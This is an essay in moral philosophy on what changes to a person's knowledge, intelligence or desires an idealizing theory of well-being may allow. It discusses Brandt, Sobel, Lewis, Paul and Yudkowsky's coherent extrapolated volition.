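# Which changes an idealized reasoner may make to its own mind

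## Why a theory of idealized values needs a rule about changing the reasoner

In idealized reflection, a philosopher imagines improving a person's mind or circumstances and then asks what the improved person would value. Many theories of well-being and of reasons for action give great authority to the answer. On these theories, what is good for someone is what an improved version of that person would want. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, rests on the same idea. The actual person is the original reasoner, and the imagined, improved one is the idealized reasoner. Every theory of this kind must specify which changes turn the original reasoner into the idealized one, because some changes to a mind correct its values and others replace them.

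### Wants that rest on mistakes

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol, and he wants to mix its contents with tonic and drink them. Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, asks whether the man has a reason to do so. The false belief would explain his drinking, and he would be acting rationally relative to that belief. Williams still finds it very odd to say that he has a reason, and concludes that he only thinks he has one. In Williams's account, a desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would satisfy it. The petrol case fits both descriptions. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because of his false belief. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that belief, but the bottle won't satisfy it.

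A friend who knew about the petrol would take the bottle away, and would not think this overrode what the man wants. People often look past one another's stated wants in this way.

The mistake can be less dramatic. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. It also describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. This case is a little different from the others because the person has no false belief to remove. They lack a want that only an experience would give them.

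These cases are fairly easy because the error is mostly about how to get something. Harder cases involve what a person wants for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire intrinsic when someone wants a thing at least partly for itself, and instrumental when someone wants it merely as a means. A person can want the same thing both for itself and as a means, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. When the gin drinker learns about the petrol, his intrinsic desires, such as the desire for the pleasure of a drink, don't change.

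People also have desires about which desires to have or act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these second-order desires central to his account of what a person is. Someone woken by a drunken reveler, for example, wants to yell out of the window and also wants not to act on that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that second-order desires are typically instrumental. The sleeper wants to hold back because yelling might bring rocks through the window. That desire can rest on a false belief just as easily as the desire for petrol did, since this reveler may never have thrown a rock. A second-order desire is therefore not necessarily deeper than the desire it is about, or a better guide to what the person values.

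Some second-order desires seem to be intrinsic. A man who enjoys a colleague's failures may wish, for no further purpose, that he didn't. Learning more facts will not settle this conflict. An idealization that removes either the enjoyment or the wish changes something he wants for its own sake.

### Idealizing subjectivism

Idealizing subjectivism extends the treatment of the gin drinker to everything a person values. It holds that a thing is valuable in itself for a person if and only if, and because, that person would value it after a specified idealization. Versions of the view differ over which attitudes count as valuing (desires, judgments or commitments) and over what the idealization involves. In the best-known versions, the idealized reasoner has full information, meaning knowledge of every fact that bears on what to want. Sobel traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's test of asking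 people acquainted with two options which one they prefer, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed it.

The words "if and only if" mean that the things valuable for a person are exactly the things the idealized reasoner would value. "Because" adds that they are valuable because the idealized reasoner would value them. Someone who believes in objective values could accept the exact match but explain it the other way round. On that explanation, certain things are good whatever anyone wants, and a perfectly informed person would want them because they would know which things these are. For a subjectivist, the idealized reasoner's wants make those things valuable. In Sobel's terms, the right desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it. David Enoch has challenged subjectivists to explain why, in that case, anyone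 should idealize at all.

A subjectivist who proposes an idealization cannot check its result the way an optician checks new lenses against a letter chart. The letters on the chart are the same whether or not the patient can read them, but there is no separate record of the person's true values, since those are whatever the right idealization yields.

### Why a theorist cannot simply hold values fixed

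An obvious rule would allow any change that leaves the person's values as they were. This would work for a machine whose goal is written in a single entry in its program. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips, and every decision the machine makes depends on that entry. An engineer could give the machine more memory, more facts and faster reasoning, then check that the entry hasn't changed. The improved machine might close its factories and open mines instead, but only its means would have changed. However, idealization adds nothing to the account of what such a machine values, because anyone can find that out by reading the entry.

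Human values have no such entry. Williams speaks of a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes not only desires but also dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects. He also insists that the set is not "statically given". Ordinary deliberation adds to it and removes from it. For example, a person may favor some development, then lose the desire for it after imagining concretely what living with it would be like.

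So the instruction to leave values alone is either too strict or empty. If it covers the whole motivational set, it rules out the ordinary reflection that Williams describes. If it covers only the person's real values, someone has to identify those first, and under idealizing subjectivism they are identified by the idealization itself. For the man who enjoys his colleague's failures, "keep his values" could mean keeping the enjoyment or keeping the wish to be rid of it.

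Human desires may be less scattered than this if Timothy Schroeder's theory, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is correct. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, a form of unconscious learning that he locates in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. If he is right, an investigator could in principle find a person's desires in one system instead of guessing at them from behavior, and could hold that tiredness or low mood weakens a desire's effects but not its strength. That would make a human being somewhat more like the paperclip machine. Critics find the theory hard to accept because it implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about. Even if the critics are wrong, a complete list of a person's desires and their strengths would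 not settle which of two conflicting desires should give way.

The reward system can change as well. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", a Dutch patient who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. His score on a standard scale of obsessive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). About half a year later he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash and dropped the Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, which he had liked for decades. When the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favorites and ignored Cash.

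This is one patient, and Mantione and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment may have changed his taste indirectly, by making him more confident. But his old taste returned whenever the current stopped, which is good evidence that the stimulation caused the change, directly or indirectly. Mr. B.'s taste changed without his learning anything bad about the Beatles.

### Why some rule is necessary

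Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in New England, underwent a much cruder change. *The neurobiology of moral sense* recounts that in 1848, when Gage was 25, an explosion drove a metal bar through his left cheek, the front of his brain and the top of his skull. He recovered physically within months, except for the sight in his left eye. His supervisors had known him as efficient and serious, but after the accident his physicians reported that he had lost the balance between his intellect and his "animal tendencies", and some friends and relatives said he was no longer Gage.

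A subjectivist theory that defines a person's good as what they would want after idealization needs a permission rule, which specifies the changes that count as idealization. Without this rule, what was good for Gage in 1847 would be whatever he would want after an iron bar had passed through his head. It would equally be whatever he would want after a year of brainwashing in a cult, or after ten years of patient study. Each of these changes would give him new values, and the three sets of values are unlikely to agree.

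Such a rule is harder to write than it looks, because an idealizing subjectivist can't use the two most natural objections to the iron bar. The first is that the bar makes people cruel and cruelty is bad, but this appeals to a standard independent of anyone's idealized wants. The second is that the bar changed what Gage valued, but reflection also changes what people value. The rule has to depend on something else, such as how the change works or what the person thinks of it.

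### Four kinds of change

The changes that theorists propose fall roughly into four kinds.

- Knowledge: the man with the bottle learns that it holds petrol.
- Intelligence: a juror who kept losing the thread of a long argument becomes able to hold all of it in mind at once.
- Emotions: a woman who is furious with her brother decides about his share of the inheritance after her anger has cooled.
- Desires: a smoker loses the craving for cigarettes, while all of the smoker's beliefs and moods stay the same.

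In practice, different kinds of change occur together. Tasting pineapple for the first time adds knowledge and creates a desire. The electrodes relieved Mr. B.'s anxiety and also changed his taste in music. A permission rule may therefore have to cover how a change is made as well as its result. A theorist could allow a smoker to lose the craving for cigarettes by learning what they do to the lungs, but not by having a surgeon remove it directly, even if both methods would leave exactly the same person.

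### Improvement, survival and authority

Three questions about any of these changes are easy to confuse: whether the change is an improvement, whether the same person survives it, and whether the idealized reasoner's wants give the original reasoner any reason to act on them now.

There is experimental evidence that people mix up whether a change is for the better with whether the person survives it. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) gave 140 participants one of two stories about an accident like Gage's. In one, a very kind man became very cruel, and in the other, a very cruel man became very kind. Participants rated the outcome from 1 (he is still the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer exists). The average was 3.26 for the change for the worse and 2.61 for the change for the better. Both averages are on the "same person" side of the scale and the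 gap is modest, but the two stories described equally large changes, so the size of the change cannot explain the gap. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change matters to survival or only distorts people's judgments about it.

The idea of a true self raises a similar problem. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Most people say the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by her second-order desire. Knobe then reverses the case, so that Sandra feels an aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends. People now tend to count the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. When she is choosing between two college majors and neither seems better, they lean towards saying that her true self favors the one she is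 drawn to without reflection. Knobe's explanation is that people assign to the true self whatever pulls a person towards the good. If so, a permission rule such as "keep only what is truly hers" would let the judge's own values affect the result unnoticed.

It is just as easy to confuse surviving a change with keeping authority over one's earlier commitments. Tobia's second experiment used a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants. The document can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks her to later in life. Again, participants were more willing to say he was the same person when the change was for the better, in a reversed version where a selfish youth grows generous. But the answer choices required anyone who thought the old man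 was the same person to also say that he could release his wife from the promise. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party is the same person at midnight, but the friend may still refuse to give them back.

A changed reasoner can also have authority without being the same person as the original, since people sensibly take advice from doctors and lawyers. And even if a person survives a change and is better for it, the change may not settle what they should have wanted before. Mr. B. began calling himself "Mr. B. II", the new and improved version, and judging by his symptoms, he was right. But his improvement doesn't show that he was wrong about Johnny Cash in 2006, when he was awaiting surgery and liked the Rolling Stones best.

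## Adding knowledge: facts, vivid imagination and first-hand experience

Adding knowledge seems the safest of the four kinds of change. The man who learns that his bottle holds petrol loses nothing he would want to keep. Most philosophers who idealize have therefore started with knowledge, and several have hoped to need little else. But a person can know an option by learning true statements about it, by picturing it, or by living it. These ways of knowing can lead to different wants, and living an option can also change the person who has to judge it.

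### Sidgwick, Rawls and the forecast

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to him. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick says this forecast has to be "emotional as well as intellectual". Someone thinking of emigrating would have to foresee both their new salary and how it would feel to spend a Sunday afternoon in a city where they know nobody.

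John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He took a person's good to be the plan they would choose after carefully considering, with all the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like. Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88, who trace this history in a post on the forum LessWrong, point out a problem. A woman who wants to see a film needs to know the showtimes. Her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look them up, so she can't simply copy the counterpart's wants. Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the counterpart would want her to want.

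### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Sidgwick and Rawls describe a state of knowledge but not how to reach it. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. He was arguing against David Hume, who held that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. For Hume, someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger makes no mistake of reason. Brandt thought that exposure to facts could weaken or destroy even an intrinsic desire.

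The procedure's name is slightly misleading, because Brandt did not mean the school of treatment called cognitive therapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic.

The procedure starts by isolating an intrinsic desire or aversion. The person stops thinking about everything the thing might lead to and checks whether the desire or aversion remains. If a man still wants to be famous after he stops thinking about money and invitations, he wants fame for itself. Sennett suggests that Brandt concentrated on intrinsic desires because they would be the hardest to change. Facts can obviously change a desire for something as a means.

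The person then takes in all the relevant available information. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare philosophy course notes, explains "available" as what the scientific theories and methods of the person's own time could in principle supply. The information must also be "ideally vivid", meaning that the person is alert, has plenty of detail, and does not doubt that it is true. One exposure may not be enough, so the person calls the information to mind repeatedly, and at an appropriate time.

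Repetition and timing matter because Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. A man who was bitten by a bad-tempered dog when he was four may still cross the street to avoid dogs, even though he knows that most are harmless. Telling him the bite statistics again will not help. But if he repeatedly pictures ordinary, friendly dogs in detail when a dog is near, the old association may fade.

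Brandt's procedure also excludes the prestige of the person giving the information, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Any of these could carry someone else's values into the result. A therapist who called the man's fear of dogs "childish" would break the rule against evaluative language.

Brandt expected four sorts of desire to die out under this treatment. The first depends on false beliefs. People learn the second from their culture, without any contact with the thing they want or despise, as when a boy picks up his parents' contempt for manual work. The third, such as a fear of dogs, arises when someone generalizes from an untypical example. The fourth is exaggerated by early deprivation, as when a rich woman craves money because she went hungry as a child.

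Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive the treatment, and rational otherwise. Desires that the treatment would produce also count as rational. He uses the word "rational" because facts and logic have by then influenced the desire as much as they can, so it can't be criticized further on those grounds. He doesn't mean that everyone ought to have the desire; if one person's love of trainspotting survives, it is rational, but a neighbor who doesn't share it isn't irrational. Brandt then proposes that philosophers could stop using the word "good" and talk about what people rationally desire.

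### Desires that survive because nothing touches them

A desire can survive Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy because the facts support it or because no fact affects it. Brandt counted the desire as rational in both cases. He acknowledged that this includes desires learned very early, some of which may resist any amount of this therapy.

Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. By Brandt's test, the desire of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger is rational. So is the desire of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his friends and his job. At the extreme, a person in a deep psychosis whom no information can reach would have only rational desires. Sennett suggests three classes instead of two. Desires that the treatment removes would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it leaves untouched would be neither.

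In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper traces the trouble to Brandt's account of relevance, on which information is relevant to a desire if and only if it affects that desire. So if medical reports about the liver don't affect a drinker's wish for oblivion, they aren't relevant to it, and nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant facts. The definition is also too broad. A man who looks forward to his sister's wedding dinner might lose all appetite for it if he vividly and accurately imagined what was happening in the other guests' stomachs. These facts about digestion change his desire, so they are relevant by Brandt's definition, but they seem to have no bearing on whether he should go. Allan Gibbard pressed this sort of objection against Brandt.

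Brandt has a partial answer to the drinker's case. Calling one desire rational doesn't settle what the person should do, because the drinker presumably also wants his family back, and that desire may also survive the treatment and be stronger. But Brandt can't call the craving itself defective without appealing to its content, which he designed the procedure to avoid. Piper argues that either a desire is rational because it survives, or it survives because the person sees that it is rational. Brandt chose the first option, as an idealizing subjectivist must.

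### Imagination and experience

David Lewis required less information than Brandt and a different way of engaging with it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. By valuing something, he meant desiring to desire it. Sobel notes that Lewis's idealized reasoner needs completely accurate powers of imagination but need not know every true proposition. For example, someone considering life as a monk must correctly imagine what it is like to get up for prayers at three on a winter morning after ten years of doing so, but needn't know the monastery's finances.

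Lewis thought this matched what people already do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting desire more than the one they started with.

Imagination has limits, though. Lewis himself observed in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that no lesson, however long, can teach someone what Vegemite tastes like. They have to taste it, or something enough like it. An idealizing theorist can therefore give a reasoner three different things: true propositions, vivid representations, and lived experience.

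Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to spend a winter at an Antarctic research station. She reads the terms of the job: high pay, forty colleagues, no flights for eight months, and months without a sunrise. She wants to go, because she is in debt and likes quiet. Then she reads the diaries of people who have wintered there, watches their films, and spends several evenings imagining seeing the same people every day and having no daylight even at noon. Now she doesn't want to go, but she has to because of a staff shortage. By August she loves the place, partly because of the small jokes the group has built up over the winter, and she signs on for another year.

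Her information was correct at every stage, but the job description left out the boredom. The diaries conveyed the boredom well but the jokes badly, because jokes like these are not funny to outsiders. Her last desire rests on the fullest acquaintance with the job, but that may not make it authoritative, because the winter may have done more than inform her. Eight months of isolation could also have made her prefer small groups or stop missing her friends, and the contract she signs in August would not show whether this had happened.

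### Which facts, and in what form

Brandt's instruction to represent facts with ideal vividness doesn't settle which representation to use. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), objected that the same facts can take many forms, such as words or pictures, and that the form affects how strongly they move people. A woman thinking of buying a motorcycle could study a table of accident rates, a surgeon's photographs, or a film shot from the handlebars on an empty coast road, all of them accurate. The photographs will probably put her off, and the film will probably win her over.

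The natural reply is to show her everything, but the order and proportions would still matter, since an hour of photographs and a minute of film may leave her with a different desire than the reverse. A theorist might reasonably ask for proportions that match the real chances, with one serious crash for every so many thousand pleasant rides. Those chances come from the table of accident rates, which is the least vivid of the three, and no single picture conveys a chance of one in a thousand. The objection shows that "all the facts, vividly" is not yet a definite instruction, and that whoever fills in the details has some influence over the result. It doesn't show that every representation is as good as every other.

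Velleman raised the related problem that no actual person could know everything. A theorist who imagines someone who does must also imagine changing that person's mind so that it can hold all that knowledge. Many different changes would make this possible, and the resulting people might want different things.

Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), asked which information should count. Brandt's restriction to information available at the time makes a person's good depend on the date. In 1854 Susannah Eley, a widow in Hampstead, had water brought from the Broad Street pump in Soho because she preferred it. The water gave her cholera, and she died. Most doctors then blamed cholera on foul air, so if the science of the day sets the limit, it is hard to call her preference a mistake. The limit itself is also unclear, since the physician John Snow had already argued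 in print that cholera spread through water.

The obvious remedy is to drop the restriction and include every truth. Loeb replies with a dilemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare presents as a conflict between two principles. The first is that how well things go for a person depends on what that person desires, and the second is that it depends on how well the person understands the facts. Brandt satisfies the first by asking how the actual person would respond to information they could take in, but he has to leave out facts that matter. Railton satisfies the second by imagining a much more capable version of the person who can take in everything. But then the desires that count belong to the capable version, so the theory loses its original appeal, which was that a person's good depends on their own desires.

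A subjectivist also can't safely include the true theory of what is good for people among the facts an idealized reasoner knows. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites Alexander Sarch's point that complete information might include this theory. The reasoner could then consult it, and the idealization would explain nothing.

Fumagalli himself proposes a less demanding standard. He distinguishes three kinds of preferences: actual preferences, which people happen to have; informed preferences, which they are able to form from accurate information and careful judgment; and ideal preferences, which would take complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He defends informed preferences and rejects ideal ones as untenable. This eases Loeb's dilemma considerably, because the reasoner remains someone the original person could become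 by reading and thinking for a while. But the standard is somewhat vague, since Fumagalli allows the amount of information to vary with the person and the choice, and a theorist still has to say how much is enough in each case.

### Comparing whole lives

Rawls asked people to compare plans of life, and comparing lives is harder than comparing flavors of ice cream. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, explains why she thinks so. Someone who eats licorice ice cream doesn't acquire different tastes from those they would have had after eating peach. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person has to be a certain sort of person already. A reasoner who could appreciate both would have to change character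 so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer one to the other. (Rosati has a separate argument, about whether such a reasoner would have any authority over the original.)

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine this reasoner leads to vexing problems, not that the reasoner is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies only to theories on which the reasoner knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory herself.

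In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel examined ways one reasoner might try to gather the experience of many lives. His argument rests on the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to live another without bias.

In the serial model, the reasoner lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Sobel uses a first kiss to show what goes wrong. A person who remembers many first kisses from earlier lives can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody would. The same problem arises for any life that depends on ignorance. A fisherman who has never left his island may be content in a way that the reasoner, who remembers forty cities, cannot share.

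In the amnesia model, the reasoner forgets each life before starting the next, so it can experience things for the first time in every life, and all the memories return at the end. crazy88 and Muehlhauser summarize Sobel's objections to this version. Suddenly recalling a life is very different from living it. Once the reasoner also remembers living in forty cities, it may be unable to weigh the fisherman's evenings as the fisherman did. The process might also drive the reasoner mad. A theorist can stipulate that the reasoner stays sane, but perhaps any version similar enough to the original person to represent their preferences would go mad, leaving no suitable reasoner. A sufficiently powerful mind could cope, but this brings back Loeb's dilemma, because the more easily a mind copes with ten thousand lives, the less reason there is to think that its preferences are this person's.

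Sobel raised two further objections. People's outlooks change over time, so the informed version of someone at 20 may disagree with the informed version of the same person at 50, and choosing between them looks arbitrary. Also, a reasoner who is used to near-perfection might see the original person's ordinary life the way people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the original person would be better off dead. That verdict could reflect the contrast between the two lives rather than the quality of the ordinary one.

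Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply by proposing a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, so no single mind would have to live every life. Some of these versions would then vote and bargain over what the person should have. The parliament needs no amnesia, and it gives the 20-year-old and the 50-year-old a way to settle their disagreement. It may not help with the "better off dead" verdict. Because no member has lived every life, members may overrate or underrate parts of their own. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, picking members at random would produce what Muehlhauser and crazy88 call "a vote by the mad".

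They offer the parliament as a way of finding out what someone values, so they can tolerate an occasional mistake. Idealizing subjectivists can't, because they have no separate standard to measure mistakes against. But subjectivists can answer some of these difficulties in another way, by saying that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better for that person. This is quite plausible for two good careers, but much less so if the disagreement extends to most of the choices people care about.

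### Experiences that change what a person wants

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the problem for a choice many people face, whether to have a child. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about or their sense of who they are. Tasting a durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is, for many people, transformative in both senses.

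Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire permanently. Friends who have accepted report that life is richer than any human could understand, and that they would never go back. Someone deciding in the ordinary way would estimate how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. But a human doesn't know what being a vampire is like and so, Paul argues, cannot assign it a value by imagining it. The friends' reports don't settle the matter, because becoming a vampire may have given them the preferences it satisfies. For example, a friend who now enjoys drinking blood may once have been a vegetarian.

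Richard Pettigrew replies that people can choose rationally without imagining the outcome. A couple deciding whether to have a child can look at how satisfied similar parents are, and treat the value of parenthood as one more thing they are uncertain about. This seems right as advice for decisions under uncertainty. Paul responds that a person who chooses this way sets aside their own perspective in favor of averages, just when it should matter most. She suggests that people can choose the experience to discover what it is like and who they will become.

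Full-information theorists cannot rely on statistics in the same way, because their reasoner is supposed to know what each option is like. To know what it is like to be the parent of a particular child, the reasoner may have to love that child, and someone who loves the child will not be neutral about whether it should exist. Removing the love afterward would distort the knowledge, because the love is a large part of what being a parent is like. A reasoner who remembered the broken nights without it would have an inaccurate memory. In this case, adding knowledge cannot be separated from editing desires, because coming to love the child does both.

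First-hand experience of an option can make a person prefer the alternative. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. If the theorist lets the reasoner sample both, the recommendation will be to stay single if marriage comes last and to marry if single life does.

These cases differ in degree. Tasting pineapple for the first time also creates a desire, but the person can judge that desire by the rest of their character, which stays the same. New parents and new vampires have much less of their old character left to judge by.

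### Doing without idealization

Some philosophers prefer not to idealize. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) bases well-being on the desires people actually have and rejects every kind of idealization. He considers idealized theories untenable but doesn't argue for this in the paper.

This view can give sensible answers even when people are ignorant, without appealing to what they would want if they were better informed. On Heathwood's version, the best outcome for someone is the one with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires across their life, which may not be the one they most want now. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart would satisfy that desire but then have others frustrated for years. The person who has never tasted pineapple would want more once they tasted it, and would get it.

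Theories that add up satisfied actual desires face another problem. Heathwood discusses Derek Parfit's example of a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take, but makes the user wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The supply is unlimited, so the desire is always satisfied. Such theories seem to imply that injecting someone with this drug does them a favor.

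Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they are genuinely attracted to it, and Heathwood holds that only this kind of desire affects well-being. His example is a smoker who spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. The smoker gets what he most wants at every moment, since he most wants not to smoke, but the month is plainly bad for him. An idealizer can explain this by saying that he would not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood's explanation is that he was never attracted to abstaining, only to the cigarettes.

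His account of the smoker is convincing, and it needs no hypothetical person. It works less well for someone who is genuinely attracted to something that isn't what they think it is, and who never finds out. Suppose a man devotes his life to the memory of a teacher he adores, who was a fraud. No later disappointment lowers the total, so the actual-desire view has to count the devotion as just as good for him as it would be if the teacher had been honest. Some people will accept that, but idealizers think he wanted to honor the man he believed his teacher was.

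### Sobel's defense of informed desires

Sobel's 2009 paper builds on this last thought. He was answering David Enoch, who challenged idealizers in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch. People clean a watch and change its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no reason to repair the watch. Enoch thought that, in the same way, if our wants made things valuable, there would be no reason to correct our wants. He suspected that idealizers were adjusting their theories to reach answers they already believed on other grounds.

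Sobel agrees that the idealization has to aim at some independent fact, but he thinks the fact is about what the option is like, not about what is valuable. He compares it to a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream. The testers might have the person clean their palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always ruin the same flavor. They can do this in double-blind conditions, with no idea which flavor should win. Each precaution gives the taster a more accurate impression of the flavors, but the taster's own liking still determines the favorite. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would hardly choose full information as the method, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

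His positive argument is that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. The woman who longs for her high school sweetheart wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination. If she would lose this desire once she understood what the real marriage would be like, she doesn't really want that marriage. Subjectivists who care about what people want can therefore justify preferring informed desires without borrowing a standard of value from elsewhere.

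Enoch also claimed that only actual desires connect a person to their good without alienating them from it. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for them to refuse to ask because the desires they would form on hearing the answer seemed alien.

Sobel's argument answers Enoch's charge by giving subjectivists a reason to idealize that doesn't depend on already knowing what is good. It supports giving a reasoner facts about what an option would be like. But it doesn't obviously support telling the rich woman that her craving for money began in a hungry childhood, if she already understands what it is like to have money. Brandt hoped this information would make such a craving die out. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't supply an accurate forecast. It can't do so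 in his own example of a first kiss or, if Paul is right, in the decision to have a first child.

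## Raising intelligence: more time, more capacity and new concepts

Velleman points out that nobody could know everything without a changed mind, so adding facts leads to adding intelligence. More intelligence is also desirable in itself, because people choose badly when they lose track of an argument as well as when they lack a fact. But "thinking better" can mean more time with the same mind, more memory and speed, or concepts the original reasoner could not grasp. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses "thought faster" for both extra time and extra neurons. It helps to distinguish these changes because some preserve more of the original reasoner than others.

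### More time with the same mind

In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, they would find an easier way, using three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it. The extra time would change only their choice of method, leaving their memory, vocabulary and temperament the same.

Extra time to think can also change a reasoner's ends. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, lists the chance to consider more arguments as a separate change from added knowledge. Its example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. That person may already have known that killings provoke more killings, without having thought it through. Allowing more time is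 the mildest way of raising intelligence, and people already do it when they sleep on a decision.

Giving a reasoner more time becomes a less mild change as the time gets longer. Yudkowsky describes having a person sit and think for a year, and also seeing what they would believe after growing up for fifty. A year of thinking mostly supplies arguments, but fifty years also bring marriages, illnesses and the deaths of friends, which may shape the person's final opinions more than any argument does. Someone who thought for a thousand years with an ordinary memory would forget most of the reasons they found in the first century, so they would need a bigger memory to make use of that much time.

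### More memory and speed

A reasoner with more memory and speed can still work with the original's concepts. The original could never check all of the new reasoner's steps, but it could understand any one of them, just as a person can check any single line of a computer's arithmetic by hand.

Better memory can change a person's values even if it gives her no facts she didn't once know. A woman may have forgiven her husband many small unkindnesses over a forty-year marriage largely because she forgot them. With perfect recall, she would remember each one, including his tone of voice. She might then love him less or, since she would also remember her own unkindnesses, more. Either way, it is hard to say whether remembering has corrected her feelings or whether forgetting was part of how she loved him.

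Some pleasures also depend on a mind's limits. A man who loves crosswords would get nothing from them if he could solve each one at a glance. Railton's version of the theory handles this fairly well, because the enhanced man can recommend crosswords to the ordinary man without enjoying them himself. But he has to remember or imagine what the ordinary man gets out of them.

### Concepts the original reasoner lacks

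Some new concepts are merely unfamiliar. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. After some years of intensive education, Fred could have an opinion about how to design an AI. Yudkowsky adds that versions of Fred whose lives happened to go differently during those years would probably design different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

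Other concepts are ones the original reasoner could never learn. No amount of training will teach a dog what a mortgage is, and a sufficiently enhanced human mind would presumably have concepts that no ordinary adult could learn. The original reasoner could not follow reasoning that used those concepts, so they could not check for themselves whether anything they care about had survived the change.

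New concepts can unsettle a desire even when they don't contradict it. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A collector who had always wanted jade then had to decide which he wanted, because his old desire didn't settle it. A much larger mind might find that "happiness" covers a dozen different things. A dealer can show the collector both stones, but nobody can show these differences to a person who is unable to grasp them.

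### From full information to a mind the size of a galaxy

Even a cautious theorist must allow more than extra time and a slightly better memory if they require the reasoner to have full information. Someone who faces one yes-or-no decision each year for fifty years has about 1.1 quadrillion possible lives ahead of them. Considering each life for one second would take roughly 36 million years, and a second is hardly enough for a vivid impression. An ordinary memory would lose almost all of it, so the reasoner needs a much larger one. It also needs a stronger imagination, because an accurate picture of a marriage includes what the marriage is like for the other person.

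The reasoner could instead look up the facts in a library, but could still compare only a few lives at a time and would depend on whoever wrote the summaries. Restricting the reasoner to relevant facts would shorten the task, but defining relevance is no easier here than it was for Brandt.

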